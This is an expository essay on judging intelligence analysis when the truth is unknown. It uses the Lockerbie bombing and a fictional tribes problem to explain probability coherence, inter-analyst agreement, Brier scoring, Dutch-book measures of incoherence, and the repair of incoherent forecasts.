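# Probability coherence and agreement between analysts as measures of analytic quality when the truth is unknown

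## Judging analysis before the answer is known

Intelligence analysts work from incomplete and sometimes deceptive information, and they tell governments what has probably happened or what may happen next. Many of their judgments are probabilities, stated in numbers or in words such as "likely". Researchers can grade a probability by comparing it with the correct answer, but in intelligence work that answer can take decades to arrive, and sometimes it never does. They have therefore turned to truth-free measures, which are scores of judgment quality that they can compute from the judgments alone. Some of these scores measure coherence, which is whether an analyst's probabilities obey the rules of probability, so that at least one probability distribution fits them all. Others measure inter-analyst reliability, which is how closely different analysts' judgments of the same material agree.

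### The Lockerbie bombing

On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan American flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie and killed 270 people. Seven officers of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) later described the hunt for those responsible in interviews collected in CIA's *Breaking New Ground*. Within about a month, suspicion centred on the PFLP-GC, a Palestinian militant group under Ahmed Jibril, and it remained there for 12 to 18 months. Many people in Malta suspected Iran, whose airliner a US warship had shot down that summer. In the autumn of 1989 suspicion began to shift to Libya. Scottish investigators had found a piece of the bomb's timer fused into a scorched shirt and traced the shirt to a shop in Malta, whose owner remembered selling similar clothes to a man he took for a Libyan. According to CIA's *Terrorist Bombing of Pan Am Flight 103*, the fragment matched a timer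 circuit made specifically for the Libyans.

Suppose an analyst in early 1989 had put the probability that the PFLP-GC carried out the Lockerbie bombing at 80 percent. The first court verdict came twelve years later, when Scottish judges sitting in the Netherlands convicted one Libyan and acquitted another. The defence had blamed the PFLP-GC. A third Libyan, whom US prosecutors accuse of making the bomb, has pleaded not guilty. Two days before jury selection in August 2026, a federal judge postponed his trial because of "newly discovered evidence", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US delays Lockerbie bombing trial over new evidence*. The trial is now due to start in 2027 (Combs, *Lockerbie bombing suspect's trial to start in 2027*, 2026).

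The evidence needed to try anyone might never have been found. One of the CIA officers pointed out that 90 seconds later the aircraft would have been over water. Another thought that investigators might still be searching if the man who found the shirt had taken it for litter and left it in the field. In either case, nobody could have scored the analyst's estimate of 80 percent.

Even a verdict does not settle every version of the question. American RadioWorks, a US public-radio documentary unit, named Iran, Syria, the PFLP-GC and Libya as candidates. It quoted the former CIA official Vincent Cannistraro, who believed that Libya carried out the bombing as "a hand-off from the PFLP-GC" after police broke up the Palestinian cell. If he is right, an analyst who blamed the PFLP-GC was partly right, and how to score the 80 percent depends on the question's exact wording.

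### Probabilities that fit together

The rules of probability are easiest to apply to a partition, a set of hypotheses of which exactly one must be true. The four Lockerbie candidates are not a partition, because two of them may have worked together and the culprit may be someone not on the list. The answers to a narrower question, such as whose agent put the suitcase into the baggage system, would come closer to a partition if they included "someone else".

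Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, gave 50 British intelligence analysts a problem about a detained man who belongs to exactly one of four fictional tribes, so the possibilities form a partition. The Acanda make up 5 percent of the population, the Bango 20 percent, the Conda 30 percent and the Dengo 45 percent. The Acanda and Conda are hostile, and the Bango and Dengo are friendly. The analysts also received twelve pieces of evidence about the man, but the tribes' shares of the population, their base rates, are enough to illustrate the coherence rules.

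Someone who knows only the base rates should give the four tribes probabilities of .05, .20, .30 and .45. These sum to 1, as the probabilities in any partition must. Additivity requires the probability of "A or B" to equal the sum of their separate probabilities when A and B cannot both be true. The man cannot be both Acanda and Conda, so the probability that he is hostile is .05 + .30 = .35. By the same rule, the probability that he is friendly is .65. Complementarity requires the probabilities of a statement and its negation to sum to 1, as .35 and .65 do, since "friendly" here means "not hostile". Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, take these requirements from the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov's axioms, which also forbid negative probabilities.

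Now suppose that an analyst with the same information answers .10, .30, .30 and .50 for the tribes and, asked separately, .35 for hostile and .65 for friendly. No single number looks absurd, and the last two satisfy complementarity. But the four tribes sum to 1.20, and the two friendly tribes sum to .80, although the analyst gave .65 for friendly. Psychologists call this common pattern, in which the parts add up to more than the whole, an unpacking effect. We can tell that the analyst has made a mistake without knowing the man's tribe. The correct probabilities for the four tribes sum to 1, so the sizes of the four errors must add up to at least .20.

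### Scoring against the truth

When the answer does arrive, the usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A careful analyst who gives a probability of .45 to "the man is a Dengo" scores .3025 if he is one and .2025 if he is not. A reckless analyst who says .90 scores .01 if he is and .81 if he is not. If the man turns out to be a Dengo, the reckless analyst looks far better, although .45 was the right probability to give. Averaging over many cases corrects this. Across 100 such detainees, 45 of whom are Dengo, the careful analyst averages about .25 and the reckless one .45. Accuracy scoring therefore needs many resolved questions of a similar kind, but an analyst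 who works on bombings like Lockerbie may see few resolved in a career.

Mean absolute error is the average distance between the stated probabilities and the correct values, ignoring whether each was too high or too low:

MAE = (|y₁ − x₁| + … + |yₖ − xₖ|) / k

Here y is a judgment, x the correct value and k the number of judgments. The analyst whose probabilities summed to 1.20 missed the four base rates by .05, .10, 0 and .05, for a mean absolute error of .05. This error can be calculated without knowing the man's actual tribe, because the task was invented and the experimenter supplied the numbers that determine the correct probabilities. For Lockerbie in 1989, there was no agreed calculation to compare anyone's judgments with.

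Collins and colleagues hold that no scoring rule is the correct one, and that the choice depends on whether the decision-maker wants to penalize large mistakes more than small ones. The Brier score does this by squaring each error, so one error of .60 adds .36 to the score, while two errors of .30 add .18 in total. Absolute error treats the two cases alike. The choice also affects whether analysts have an incentive to report honestly when the correct value is an outcome of 1 or 0. If 45 percent of detainees are Dengo, an analyst who always says .45 has an expected absolute error of .495, while one who always says 0 has an expected absolute error of .45. Under the Brier score, .45 is the best answer to give.

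### Coherence and correspondence

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond distinguished two standards for judgment. Coherence is how well judgments fit with one another, and correspondence, or accuracy, is how well they fit the facts. Collins and colleagues write that this distinction has long divided decision science into two camps, and that few studies have examined how the two properties are related in individual people.

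Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate. Suppose a second analyst mixes up the base rates and answers .45, .30, .20 and .05 for the tribes, .65 for hostile and .35 for friendly. Every sum is right, but the mean absolute error for the tribes is .25, five times that of the first analyst, whose numbers did not add up.

People whose probabilities are coherent may also tend to know more or take more care. Early studies by George Wright, Peter Ayton and others found no consistent correlation between coherence and accuracy. Collins and colleagues argue that it is premature to conclude there is none, because the studies were too small to detect a correlation reliably and scored accuracy and coherence differently: the accuracy score squared the errors, so overestimates and underestimates both counted, while the coherence score averaged the raw errors, so probability sums that were too high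 cancelled out sums that were too low. Some later work found correlations, for example in predictions of baseball results. In a large geopolitical forecasting tournament, the top 2 percent of forecasters by accuracy were also more coherent than the rest. All of this evidence comes from questions whose answers eventually became known.

### Reliability and validity

Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, makes a similar distinction between reliability and validity. A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if it gives the right result. Repeat reliability is the degree to which one analyst gives the same judgment when asked a second time, and inter-analyst reliability is the degree to which different analysts give the same judgment.

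Disagreement, like incoherence, is evidence of error. If two analysts study the same file and one gives a claim a probability of .20 and the other .80, their average error is at least .30, whatever the correct probability is. Agreement is harder to interpret. For most of 1989, the investigators of the Lockerbie bombing focused mainly on the PFLP-GC, which was the wrong group if the Scottish court was right. They were also reading many of the same early reports, so each additional person who suspected the PFLP-GC added less evidence than an independent judgment would have.

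The same distinction applies to the people and forms that grade analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, has a scale for rating analytic reports. In *The ODNI rating scale issues abound*, the philosopher Tim van Gelder (2019) treats the scale's reliability and validity as separate questions. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, argue that confidence in ODNI's standards rests on three assumptions: that different evaluators can apply the standards consistently, that a report which scores well contains good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to accurate judgments. Unless the third assumption holds, a high rating is weak evidence that a report is right, but their experiments addressed only the first two and left the third for a future study.

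### What agencies ask of their analysts

The US intelligence community's standards for analysis grew out of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. In 2004 Congress called for explicit standards, and ODNI issued them in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The revised version, *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysis to be objective, timely, independent of politics and informed by all available sources. It also sets nine "tradecraft" standards, or rules of working method. Among other things, analysts must explain their uncertainties, assess plausible alternative hypotheses, and write reports that are "internally consistent".

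The directive also fixes the meaning of probability words. Analysts must choose from one of two sets of terms:

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
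| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

An analyst's confidence in the basis for a judgment is separate from the judgment's probability, and the directive forbids putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. Long before the table existed, in January 1976, the US Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its major product lines, according to an article published by the CIA.

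Readers can use the table to spot gross incoherence. For example, a report that calls each of two mutually exclusive explanations "likely" gives them a combined probability of at least 110 percent. Smaller violations go undetected because each term covers a range of probabilities. The analyst who gave the four tribes probabilities of .10, .30, .30 and .50 would, in the directive's terms, be calling them very unlikely, unlikely, unlikely and a roughly even chance, but probabilities that sum to 1 can also fit those terms. The directive does not tell analysts to make the probabilities of alternative hypotheses sum to 1.

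The eighth tradecraft standard calls for the most accurate judgments possible given the available information, and for enough clarity to permit "assessment for accuracy when all necessary information is available". Reviewers at ODNI and in the agencies routinely evaluate reports against the standards before that information is available.

Agencies also teach structured methods. Among the best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA and which official guidance recommends to guard against settling on one explanation too early. As Mandel and colleagues describe the method, the analyst draws up a table with the hypotheses, preferably a partition, across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst rates each piece of evidence against each hypothesis from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), then adds up only the negative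 ratings and ranks the hypothesis with the least inconsistency first. The analyst can remove evidence that does not help distinguish between the hypotheses.

Because positive ratings do not count in ACH, a hypothesis with ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2 loses to one with 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. Mandel and colleagues consider this indefensible because it ignores evidence in a hypothesis's favour. They also object that the method never defines "consistent", which might mean that the evidence is probable if the hypothesis is true, or that the hypothesis is probable given the evidence. The method also does not require analysts to consider base rates, such as the fact that only one person in twenty is an Acanda. It takes experiments to find out whether analysts judge better with ACH than without it. The method only ranks hypotheses, so an analyst who is asked for probabilities has to produce them some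 other way, and they may not add up to 100%.

Failing a check of coherence or agreement proves that there is an error, even when the truth is unknown. Passing is harder to interpret. An analyst who mixes up the base rates can still give coherent probabilities, and analysts misled by the same report can agree on a wrong answer. The question is how much passing these checks should raise confidence in a judgment. People who rely on AI systems for answers they cannot check face the same question.

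## How incoherence is measured

To measure incoherence, a researcher asks an analyst for the probabilities of several logically related claims and calculates how far they are from satisfying the constraints those relations impose. The researcher has to know how the claims are related, but not which of them are true.

### Choosing related questions

Any single probability between 0 and 1 is coherent, so a test of coherence needs at least two questions. Collins and colleagues reanalysed experiments in which 58 psychology students judged four statements on each of 60 topics. For the moon landing, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man to set foot on the moon, that Armstrong was not the first, that Buzz Aldrin was the first, and that either Armstrong or Aldrin was. Complementarity requires the probabilities of the first two statements to sum to 1. Since only one man can have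 been first, additivity requires the probability of "Armstrong or Aldrin" to equal the sum of the probabilities for each man. A student who has never heard of either man can still satisfy both rules.

The table below uses the tribes problem, with its base rates of .05, .20, .30 and .45, to illustrate six usable constraints, including those two. Mandel and colleagues also told the analysts that 10 percent of people in each of the Acanda and Bango tribes are under 40, compared with 90 percent in each of the Conda and Dengo tribes.

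| Constraint | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complementarity | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | hostile .35, not hostile .65 |
| Additivity | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B), if A and B cannot both be true | hostile = .05 + .30 = .35 |
| Nested events | P(A) ≤ P(B), if A cannot be true without B | Acanda (.05) ≤ hostile (.35) |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is no greater than P(A) or P(B) | Dengo and under 40 (.405) ≤ Dengo (.45) |
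| Total probability | P(E) = the sum of P(H) × P(E given H) over a partition | under 40 = .005 + .02 + .27 + .405 = .70 |
| Bayes' theorem | P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / P(E) | Dengo, given under 40 = .405 / .70 = .58 |

The rules for nested events and conjunctions only set limits, so they leave many wrong answers undetected. For example, an analyst who puts "Dengo" at .45 and "Dengo and under 40" at .20 breaks neither rule. The last two rules are stricter, but they require the analyst to also give conditional probabilities, such as the probability that a Dengo is under 40. They also involve multiplying one answer by another, which makes the nearest coherent set harder to compute. Earlier studies mostly used rules that involve only addition and subtraction, and Collins and colleagues extended the method to conditional probabilities.

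The simplest score counts how many constraints a person meets. *Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences* describes such a test, with a maximum of 20 points. Participants estimate the chance that each of ten events will happen to them in the next year and in the next five years. They earn up to ten points for keeping their one-year estimates no higher than the matching five-year estimates. Six more points are for nested events, such as dying in a terrorist attack and dying of any cause, and four are for complements, such as having a car accident and remaining accident-free. Someone who answers 50 percent to all 20 questions gets full marks. The count also gives a violation of one percentage point the same weight as a violation of fifty.

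### Collecting the answers

In experiments published in 2005, David Mandel found that people answered related questions more coherently when the questions came one right after another. Mandel and colleagues asked the four tribe questions this way, so they expect more incoherence in real analytic work, where the logical links between assessments are harder to see. An analyst who notices that four answers must sum to 1 can also adjust the last one to fit, and then a good score partly reflects arithmetic. For this reason, some experimenters scatter related questions among unrelated ones.

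Rounding can also move totals away from 100. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, asked students for probabilities on a scale from 0 to 100, and about 55 percent of the answers were multiples of 5. Someone who believes that three hypotheses are equally likely and rounds each to 35 percent gets a total of 105. Rounding to the nearest 5 percent changes each answer by at most 2.5 points, so it can change the total for four hypotheses by at most 10 points, and rounding alone can't explain a total of 120.

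### Three ways to compute a score

The signed sum of additivity violations adds up the differences between the parts and the whole. For the tribes problem, where A, B, C and D stand for the answers for the four tribes, it is:

signed sum = (A + C − hostile) + (B + D − friendly)

The analyst who answered .10, .30, .30 and .50 for the tribes, .35 for hostile and .65 for friendly scores .05 + .15 = .20. The positive sign means the parts exceeded the whole. However, errors in opposite directions cancel. Another analyst might answer .15, .15, .40 and .30 for the tribes, with the same .35 for hostile and .65 for friendly. The hostile tribes then sum to .55, which is .20 too high, and the friendly tribes sum to .45, which is .20 too low. The signed sum is 0, although no probability distribution fits the answers.

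Incoherence distance avoids this problem. It is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance from the stated probabilities p to the nearest coherent set c:

distance = √((p₁ − c₁)² + … + (pₖ − cₖ)²)

Mandel and colleagues give the example of an analyst who answers .2, .3, .4 and .3 for the four tribes. These answers total 1.20, so they must be reduced by .20 in all. Taking the full .20 from one answer would give a distance of .20. Because the formula squares each change, the distance is smallest when the reduction is spread equally, with .05 taken from each answer. The nearest coherent set is therefore .15, .25, .35 and .25, and the distance is √(4 × .05²) = .10. If equal cuts would make an answer negative, or if the questions overlap in more complicated ways, a computer finds the nearest set by quadratic programming, a standard method for minimizing sums of squares under constraints.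 The nearest set also serves as a repaired version of the answers.

A third score treats the probabilities as betting odds. Suppose an analyst who gives a claim a probability of .40 must buy or sell, at a price of .40, a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. A Dutch book is a set of such bets that guarantees the analyst's opponent a profit. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that probabilities are coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use this theorem to measure incoherence as the largest profit an opponent can guarantee per unit staked.

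Their example comes from a language model's forecasts of a stock's return on the next day, in units of the stock's recent standard deviation. The model gave a probability of .4000 that the return would be between −1 and 0, .3833 that it would be between 0 and 1, and .8167 that it would be between −1 and 1. The first two should sum to the third, but they sum to only .7833. An opponent can exploit the gap as follows:

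1. Buy a third of a ticket on each of the two narrow ranges, for .7833 / 3 = .2611.
2. Sell a third of a ticket on the wide range, for .8167 / 3 = .2722.
3. Keep the difference of .0111. If the return falls in the wide range, one of the narrow tickets pays a third, which covers the third owed on the ticket sold. If it falls outside, no ticket pays.

The three bets have a total size of 1, so the guaranteed profit is about .011 per unit staked. In general, the score is the answer to a maximization problem:

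profit = the maximum over b of the minimum over j of Σᵢ bᵢ (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here bᵢ is the size of the bet on claim i, negative if the opponent sells, and pᵢ is the claim's stated probability. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if claim i is true in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The opponent chooses the bets to maximize their profit in the worst outcome. Without the limit on total stakes, the opponent could keep doubling every bet to double the profit, so any incoherent set of probabilities would score infinity.

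Andrews and Sarkar show that this profit is also the set's distance from coherence, meaning the smallest number x such that changing each answer by no more than x can make the set coherent. In the stock example, raising .4000 and .3833 by .0111 each and lowering .8167 by the same amount makes the answers coherent. Rounding to the nearest .05 moves each answer by at most .025, so a coherent person who rounds this way can lose at most .025 per unit staked. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, so rounding could account for no more than .00005 of any profit they found.

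The scores for several sets of answers compare as follows:

| Answers | Signed sum | Incoherence distance | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tribes .2, .3, .4, .3 | +.20 | .10 | .05 |
| Tribes .5, .5, .5, .5 | +1.00 | .50 | .25 |
| Stock ranges .4000 and .3833, union .8167 | −.033 | .019 | .011 |
| Tribes .15, .15, .40, .30, hostile .35, friendly .65 | 0 | .16 | .07 |

Of the three measures, only the signed sum shows whether people overestimate or underestimate the parts. Incoherence distance reflects every violation, while guaranteed profit depends on the worst one, because an opponent with a limited stake bets where the return is highest. If an analyst makes the same mistake in two unrelated cases, the distance for the two together is about 41 percent higher than for one, but the profit is unchanged.

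### How the choice of questions affects the score

The last analyst in the table gave probabilities for the four tribes that sum to 1, so a researcher who had asked only about the tribes would have recorded perfect coherence. Adding the two questions about hostile and friendly reveals the contradiction and raises the guaranteed profit from 0 to .07.

Adding questions cannot lower the guaranteed profit, because the opponent can ignore the new questions and place the old bets. Incoherence distance cannot fall either, since each new question adds a squared difference that is zero or more. The signed sum can rise or fall. Scores are therefore comparable only between people who answered the same questions, and a score of zero does not show how coherent a person's answers to other questions would be.

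A coherence test cannot detect a forecaster who is coherent but wrong, whatever questions it includes. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent.

### Incoherence in words

A reader can test a report that uses the probability terms of Directive 203 by checking whether any coherent set of numbers fits the terms' ranges. For a set of outcomes of which exactly one must occur, the terms are incoherent if the lower ends of their ranges add up to more than 100 percent or the upper ends add up to less than 100 percent.

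A report that calls both a claim and its negation "likely" is incoherent, because "likely" means at least 55 percent and the two probabilities must add up to 100 percent. Whatever numbers the analyst had in mind, the incoherence distance is at least .07 and the guaranteed profit is at least .05. Calling both "unlikely" (20 to 45 percent) is also incoherent, because the two probabilities then add up to at most 90 percent. A report that calls it "likely" that two events will both happen, but calls one of them "unlikely", breaks the conjunction rule.

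Many larger errors go undetected when analysts report probabilities in words. An analyst who privately gives a claim 75 percent and its negation 40 percent can write "likely" and "unlikely", as would a coherent analyst who gives them 70 and 30 percent. An analyst who gives each of four competing hypotheses 40 percent, for a total of 160, can call all four "unlikely", because the same word would fit 25 percent each. Calling six competing hypotheses "unlikely" would be incoherent, because the word means at least 20 percent and the total would be at least 120 percent.

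The errors do not seem to depend on the use of numbers. The survey *Medicine in words and numbers* asked participants to judge the probabilities of all the possible diagnoses in three medical cases. The totals exceeded 100 percent in every case and on all three response scales, including a verbal one. They rose further when the survey replaced part of the "other" category with specific diagnoses.

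### Why people are incoherent

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain such results by the way people weigh evidence. According to their theory, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. They assess how much support the evidence gives to the hypothesis in question and to its alternative, and the probability they give is the hypothesis's share of the total:

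P = support for the hypothesis / (support for the hypothesis + support for the alternative)

Unpacking a hypothesis, or listing the specific ways it could be true, usually increases its support because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked. If each of the four tribes receives one unit of support when named, but "some other tribe" receives only two units instead of three, each tribe gets a probability of 1/3 and the four sum to 1.33. With only two hypotheses, such as hostile and friendly, each is the other's alternative, so their probabilities sum to 1 even if the person has judged the support badly. The theory therefore predicts that people's probabilities will satisfy complementarity on average for two hypotheses, but sum to more than 1 for three or more.

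Mandel's 2005 experiments showed how large the effect can be for a subject that intelligence analysts work on. Undergraduates forecast the probability of terrorism, of terrorism by Al Qaeda, and of terrorism by operatives unaffiliated with Al Qaeda. Mandel and colleagues report that the two specific forecasts added up to 2.4 times the general one on average. At that ratio, someone who gives terrorism a 10 percent chance would give the two specific kinds a combined 24 percent.

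Some people also confuse the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence with the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, which psychologists call the inverse fallacy. An analyst who learns only that the detained man is under 40 and makes this mistake would answer .10, .10, .90 and .90 for the four tribes, which sum to 2.00. The correct answers are about .01, .03, .39 and .58. The inverse fallacy can also produce totals below 1 when the evidence is improbable under every hypothesis. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, cites an earlier experiment in which the probabilities of a hypothesis and its negation summed to .916 on average, contrary to what support theory predicts. Mandel calls totals below 1 "subadditive", but Tversky and Koehler use the same word for parts that sum to more than the whole.

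Others answer .5 when they mean that they have no idea. Psychologists call the resulting surplus of .5 answers the "fifty-fifty blip". A person who does this for all four tribes reaches a total of 2 and an incoherence distance of .50. A test of complementarity does not detect this habit, since .5 and .5 sum to 1. But in the moon-landing questions, a student who answers .5 throughout violates additivity, because .5 for Armstrong and .5 for Aldrin should make 1 for "Armstrong or Aldrin". This may be one reason why additivity was the most useful constraint for scoring among those tried in those experiments.

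Costello and Watts argue that much incoherence is random error in people who otherwise follow the rules of probability. In their model, a person estimates a probability by recalling past cases and counting those in which the event happened, but misreads each case with a small probability d. A misreading can turn a "no" into a "yes" or the reverse. Rare events have more "no" cases to misread, so their estimates drift upwards, and the estimates for common events drift downwards. The average estimate of an event with probability P is:

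average estimate = P + d − 2dP

If d is .10, a person who has seen the four tribes in their true proportions of .05, .20, .30 and .45 will on average estimate .14, .26, .34 and .46, which sum to 1.20. The estimates for hostile and friendly average .38 and .62, which sum to 1. Noise alone can therefore produce the pattern that support theory predicts. In general, the sum of the estimates for n mutually exclusive events exceeds the estimate for their union by (n − 1)d on average. Averaging a person's repeated answers would reduce the random scatter but not this excess.

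The model also accounts for some violations of the conjunction rule. The best-known example is Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's problem about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student concerned with social justice. In some versions, more than 80 percent of participants rated "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller". If two estimates have nearly the same average, random error will often put them in the wrong order, but in the simple model this can happen at most half the time. Costello and Watts attribute the higher rates to confusing features of the Linda problem, and cite better-controlled experiments with rates between 10 and 50 percent.

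To test the model, Costello and Watts looked for combinations of answers in which the errors should cancel. One is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), which must equal 0 for any two events. In their first experiment, 83 people estimated how often various kinds of weather occur in Ireland. Participants broke the conjunction rule in 49 percent of cases, yet the combination averaged only 0.66 on a 100-point scale. Individual values had a standard deviation of 27 points, so a group can look almost perfectly coherent by an average signed score while most of its members are not. In a second experiment with 66 people, the same combination averaged −3.90 and another that should also equal 0 averaged 3.82. Costello and Watts emphasize that the two together average −0.01, but averaging a negative and a positive deviation makes the fit look better than it was. They also found that people with noisier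 answers broke the conjunction rule more often (a correlation of .57). This is more persuasive, although they estimated the noise from other answers by the same people about the same weather.

Costello and Watts see it as an advantage that their model implies complementarity, which they regard as an extra assumption in support theory. But their model also has trouble explaining complementary answers that average .916, and it doesn't easily explain the terrorism forecasts. With two parts, the model limits the average sum of the parts to twice the average estimate of the whole, however large the noise, and Mandel's ratio of 2.4 exceeds that limit. An average of individual ratios can exceed it if a few people give very low estimates for the whole, but mentioning Al Qaeda probably also brought to mind attacks that the word "terrorism" had not.

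## Repairing incoherent probabilities, and what the repair guarantees

The analyst who gave the four tribes probabilities of .2, .3, .4 and .3 can repair them by moving to the nearest coherent set, .15, .25, .35 and .25. Replacing stated probabilities with a nearby coherent set is called coherentization, and it requires no knowledge of which hypothesis is true. This repair always improves the analyst's total Brier score, whichever hypothesis turns out to be true, but the improvement can be small and individual probabilities can become less accurate.

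### Stated probabilities as noisy readings

Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, compared repairing incoherent probabilities to correcting a surveyor's measurements. Small errors make a surveyor's distances and angles inconsistent with the laws of geometry, so the surveyor adjusts them until they fit. Lindley and colleagues likewise treated each stated probability as a noisy reading of a coherent probability that the person holds but cannot report exactly. If the errors are independent, normally distributed and of similar size, the best estimates are the coherent probabilities that minimize the sum of squared changes, which makes them the nearest coherent set in Euclidean distance.

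One of Lindley and colleagues' subjects gave probabilities for five causes of his own eventual death: cancer, heart disease, stroke, other natural causes and unnatural causes. They added up to .83, which the researchers thought might be because the topic was unpleasant. To bring the total to 1, least squares adds .17 / 5 = .034 to each. This treats all five answers as equally reliable, so the researchers also asked the subject for a range around each one. In a second repair, they moved the answers with wide ranges further.

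Asking related questions can also improve a single estimate. In another example, someone puts the probability of a major US energy crisis in the next decade at .70. Asked separately, the person says .50 if new solar technology arrives, .80 if it does not, and gives an even chance that it arrives. These answers imply a probability of .5 × .50 + .5 × .80 = .65. If the errors are independent and the even chance is exact, the reconciled estimate is .67, with a third of the variance of the original answer. But someone who exaggerates the danger probably does so in every answer, which would make the errors correlated. With correlations of .5, the reconciled estimate is still .67, with two-thirds of the original variance.

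These repairs estimate what the person believes, which may be wrong. Lindley and colleagues therefore described a second, "external" approach, in which an investigator asks how likely the person would be to give these answers if the claim were true and if it were false. For someone who gives a claim .60 and its negation .30, the least-squares repair is .65 for the claim. In their example, the investigator arrives at .77, having judged that this person is more likely to give such answers when the claim is true. To make that judgment, the investigator needs an opinion about the person's accuracy and cannot get one from coherence alone.

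### A better forecast whatever happens

Repair can be justified without assumptions about noise. Bruno de Finetti, who proved the Dutch book theorem, also proved a version of it for the Brier score. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014) explain in *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts* that a finite set of forecasts is open to a sure loss in betting exactly when another set has a lower total Brier score in every outcome. Predd, Osherson and colleagues extended the result to all continuous proper scoring rules in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007; published version 2009).

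A scoring rule is proper if people can minimize their expected penalty only by reporting the probability they believe. Let s(1, x) be the penalty for answering x when the claim is true, and s(0, x) the penalty when it is false. The rule is proper if, for every probability p, the expected penalty

p × s(1, x) + (1 − p) × s(0, x)

is smallest at x = p and nowhere else. The Brier score is proper. Absolute error is not, because it can reward someone who believes .45 for answering 0, as in the Dengo example.

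The theorem concerns the total penalty over all the claims in a forecast. It has two parts:

1. For every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast has a lower total penalty in every possible outcome.
2. For a coherent forecast, no other forecast does at least as well in every possible outcome.

Predd and colleagues illustrate this with two events, one of which includes the other. Suppose the events are an attack this month and an attack this year. A forecaster who gives them probabilities of .95 and .55, respectively, is incoherent, because an attack this month is also an attack this year. The nearest coherent forecast gives .75 to both. The table shows the total Brier penalties for these two forecasts and for a coherent forecast of .60 and .90.

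| Outcome | .95 and .55 (incoherent) | .75 and .75 (repaired) | .60 and .90 (coherent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack this month | .205 | .125 | .170 |
| Attack later this year | 1.105 | .625 | .370 |
| No attack this year | 1.205 | 1.125 | 1.170 |

Both coherent forecasts beat the incoherent one in every row, but neither consistently beats the other, so choosing between them requires evidence about attacks.

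Pruss (2021) reports in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* that the theorem also holds for continuous rules that do not simply add up a penalty for each claim. Pruss proves that a condition weaker than continuity is enough, and describes a discontinuous proper rule that fails it.

### Why the nearest coherent set does better

For the Brier score, the proof is geometric. Suppose an analyst gives claim A a probability of .9 and its negation .3. This forecast is the point (.9, .3) on a graph with the probability of A on the horizontal axis and the probability of "not A" on the vertical axis. The outcome is the point (1, 0) if A is true and (0, 1) if it is false. The coherent forecasts are the points on the straight line between these two.

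The stated forecast (.9, .3) lies off the line, and the nearest point on the line is (.8, .2). The path between them meets the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the stated forecast to either outcome is therefore the squared distance to the repaired forecast plus the squared distance from there to the outcome. The squared distance from a forecast to the outcome is the same thing as its total Brier penalty. The repair therefore lowers the penalty by .02 in both cases:

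- if A is true, .10 = .02 + .08
- if A is false, 1.30 = .02 + 1.28

With more claims, each possible outcome is a list of 1s and 0s, and the coherent forecasts are all the weighted averages of those lists. They form a convex set, which means that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Let f be the stated forecast, g the nearest coherent forecast and v the outcome. The angle at g between the directions to f and v is at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a short step from g towards v would stay inside the set and come closer to f, so g would not be the nearest point. It follows that

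‖f − v‖² ≥ ‖f − g‖² + ‖g − v‖²

where ‖f − v‖² is the squared distance between f and v. When the angle is more than 90 degrees, the repair gains more than the minimum. In the attack example, the minimum gain is .08, but the repair gains .48 if the attack comes later in the year.

For other proper rules, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a Bregman divergence, which is the expected extra penalty under the scoring rule for reporting one probability when another is correct. Swapping the two probabilities can change its value, but it satisfies the same inequality.

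The second part of the theorem follows from the definition of "proper". A coherent forecast fits some probability distribution over the outcomes. If that distribution is correct, the forecast has a lower expected penalty than any other. Another forecast whose penalty was no higher in any outcome could not have a higher expected penalty, so no such forecast exists.

### How much error incoherence reveals

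Since ‖g − v‖² cannot be negative, the total squared error is at least the square of the incoherence distance. In *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, Hess and Levine (2024) state more generally that, whatever the outcome, repair lowers the total penalty by at least the measured incoherence, provided that the measure comes from the scoring rule in use.

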